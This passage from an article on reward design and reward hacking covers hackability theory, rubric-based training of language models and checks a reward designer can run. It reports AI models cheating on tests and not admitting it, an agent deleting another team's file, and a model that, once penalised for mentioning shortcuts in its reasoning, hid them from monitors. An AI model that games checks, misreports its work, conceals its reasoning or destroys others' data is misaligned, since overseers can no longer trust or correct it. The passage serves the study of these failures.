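| Weighted checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Meet the easy criteria and skip the important one |
| Learned model of people's preferences | No | No | No separate result to measure | Produce features that the model overrates, such as length |
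| 2 for a high score, nothing for a perfect one | Yes | Yes | No | Spoil perfect results |

The last rule comes from the cheating example in which no monotone reward works.

### Few parameters, much tuning

A short reward rule can depend on a lot of hidden tuning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on training self-driving cars. The eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had all started with a weighted sum of measured quantities, then changed the weights or the quantities by trial and error until the car drove well enough. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so readers of the other nine could not have checked the rule, even if it was short.

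Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that rewards tuned this way can overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings. Sorg's fishing example gives a reason to expect this, because a slightly longer training time changed which behaviour the best reward encouraged.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each reward separately, although training maximises the total. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for reaching the door, which ends the run, and 0.1 for every step it spends within sight of the door. Each reward looks sensible on its own, but if 20 steps remain, the robot earns 2 by waiting outside and only 1 by going straight in.

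### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of making the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average total under the proxy. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

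J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise it is unhackable. A reward is trivial on the set if every policy in it earns the same.

Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open subset, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set rank its policies identically. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, meets this condition. The set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one and the set of all nearly deterministic policies also meet it. On any of these sets, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

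The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is linear in its visit counts, which are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Given two non-constant linear functions, unless one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, some direction of change raises one and lowers the other. In an open set of policies, a small change of policy can move the visit counts in that direction.

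Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on which policies are available. Suppose a household robot's cleaning is worth 1 for each of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, this proxy is unhackable, because skipping the kitchen loses no more value than cleaning another room adds. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten gets a proxy reward of 0.9 for work worth 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every time, its proxy reward rises to 1 but the value of its work falls to 1.

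Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A designer who can restrict a system to a few known policies may therefore be able to use a simplified reward safely. But the proxy has to suit those policies. A proxy that rewarded only the attic would rank the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, even for a robot that never acts at random.

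The theorem also applies to monotone rewards, even when the designer can observe the true value of each result. Suppose answers are worth 0, 6 or 10, and the reward is 1 for any answer worth at least 6 and 0 otherwise. A system that always produces a 6 earns 1. A system that produces a 10 four times in five and a 0 otherwise earns only 0.8 on average, although its answers are worth 8 on average. To rank all such mixtures correctly, the reward must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the value. This argument for linear rewards doesn't depend on Carroll's theorem, but it also requires a measure of what the designer wants.

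The theorem applies equally to simple and elaborate proxies. A reward with a billion parameters is just as hackable as one with two, unless it ranks every policy correctly. The definition of hackability is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts even the smallest reversal in ranking, including reversals between policies that training would never reach. A hackable reward need not lead to hacking, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

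### Learned models and checkable tests

A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Training heavily to increase its score can make the answers worse. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. This happened with hand-written rewards as well as learned ones. In the 2022 experiments, hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

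A fixed rule can replace the learned reward model when a computer can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rules in 2025 to train its R1 model on reasoning tasks. It explained that a system may exploit a learned reward model during large-scale training, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. These are good reasons to prefer a rule for checking mathematical answers, but they are weaker for programming, where the rule usually runs a limited set of tests. A program can recognise those tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

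Such exploitation is easy to reproduce. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that reward hacking appeared consistently across a range of models and settings in experiments with open models, training environments and algorithms. Finished models also cheat on checkable tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

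Cheating also varies widely between models that face the same scoring rules. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A rule's exploitability therefore cannot be judged from the rule alone, because one system may leave a loophole untouched that another uses most of the time. The results are only weak evidence of which rewards the companies used in training.

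Learning to exploit a reward may affect behaviour on other tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), scores on tests of misaligned behaviour rose when models began to hack their rewards, but did not rise in runs where models never learned to hack. Results with open models were more mixed, with severe misalignment on some tests but no consistent effect across all of them.

### Rubrics: readable rules with many parts

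Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a computer can check directly. Designers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have a second language model (the grader) check the answer against each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Anyone can read a rubric, but it may be long. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analysed a collection with about 26 criteria per question.

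The researchers trained a small open model on medical and science questions and separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. To find the grader's mistakes, they took the criteria for which the model had earned new credit in the last 25 training steps and had three stronger models check the same answers. With a weak grader, the share of new medical credit that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that its training reward did not show.

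Using a better grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. After training with the better grader on medical questions, the three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

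Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics tend to list. About 90 per cent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent was on being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts that should appear is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. Their evidence for this is only correlational, and they trained each main configuration once.

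*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up the criteria causes the trouble. Another small model was trained on medical questions, with three runs for each reward. A language model then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well answers meet detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness measures whether they meet separate criteria written by physicians, such as that an emergency referral should be clear.

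| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

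Under the weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, so a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about urgent care. A model can therefore make up for missing the crucial decision by meeting several easy criteria, much as the salesperson puts all his time into the task that pays more per hour. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

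Grouping criteria changes how much reward each one adds. Suppose three criteria have a weight of 1 each. Under a sum, meeting one of them always adds 1. If they count only when all three are met, meeting one adds, on average, 3 times the probability that the other two are met. That is 2.43 if each of the others is met independently with probability 0.9, and only 0.12 if each is met with probability 0.2. Grouping therefore gives little reward for meeting an easy criterion when the others are unlikely to be met, and much more for meeting the last one a good answer lacks.

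Both rules are readable, monotone in the criteria, and made up of the same sentences, so readability can't explain the large difference in appropriateness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking often arises because a single score compresses a complex goal too much, and that rubrics narrow the loopholes. In the medical experiment, by contrast, one overall score beat the sum on both measures. But the grader that gave the overall score had read the whole rubric, so written criteria may still help if the designer doesn't reward each one separately.

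The results also depend on the task. With the usual sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while an overall score and grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 each. A designer therefore can't choose one way of combining criteria for every task.

### A penalty on written reasoning

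A readable rule can also reduce the evidence of bad behaviour without reducing the behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

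*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account in Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61 per cent figure is the fall in how often words related to hacking appeared, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

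If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and acknowledged ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty therefore reduced the wording it targeted but did not prevent shortcuts, and it made them harder for a human or automated monitor to find. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning can become misleading even without such a penalty. In the experiments with open models, adding a common term that keeps the trained model close to the original led it to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt. A designer who sees no mention of cheating in the reasoning should still inspect the solutions.

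### Checks for a reward designer

Like a principal checking a contract, the designer should search for bad behaviour that earns a high reward. She can write examples herself, score them and compare their scores with those of honest work. She can also plant loopholes whose use software can reliably detect, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does in programming tasks. This measures how readily the system cheats, but it doesn't reveal loopholes she has overlooked.

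The search should include cases that look easy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used an automated search to choose driving situations for testing a reward. This search improved the rewards more than choosing situations at random or by how hard they looked. In one useful case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

The designer should also vary the learner. If a small change in the algorithm, the model or the length of training produces very different behaviour, she may have tuned the reward to one system's weaknesses. Some failures carry over between models, but not all do. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growing exploitation of the weak grader in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test of whether training on checkable rewards makes a model favour whatever its grader scores highly. *Does RLVR make Olmo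 a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3, where it did not appear.

Training can do damage early, so its length matters. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A designer who evaluates only the final model would not see when she should have stopped training.

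Some problems are visible before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made small edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

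Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved either reward by about 1 point, so deleting the most important advice affected the weighted sum about as much as rewording did. This check requires no training, only a list of edits that should raise or lower the reward.

The designer can also shift the reward's weights slightly and retrain to learn whether the behaviour depends on their exact values. In the medical experiment, a reweighted sum gave an appropriateness of 25.3, almost the same as the original 26.0, and both results were poor. This reward fails because of its form, unlike the six-outcome contract, which fails when one number is slightly wrong.

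Finally, she can train a second system with a simpler rule and compare the two on a measure that neither rule used. One version of the medical experiment merged all the groups into one, so an answer either passed or failed. Appropriateness was nearly unchanged, at 36.9 against 36.8 with several groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. The algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so it could learn nothing from the roughly two-thirds of cases in which all the answers received the same reward.

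The comparison should include training without a reward. When the same model learned to imitate example answers from the rubric collection, it scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than before training and far higher than with any of the rewards. Its coverage was about as good as with the best reward, but its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points.
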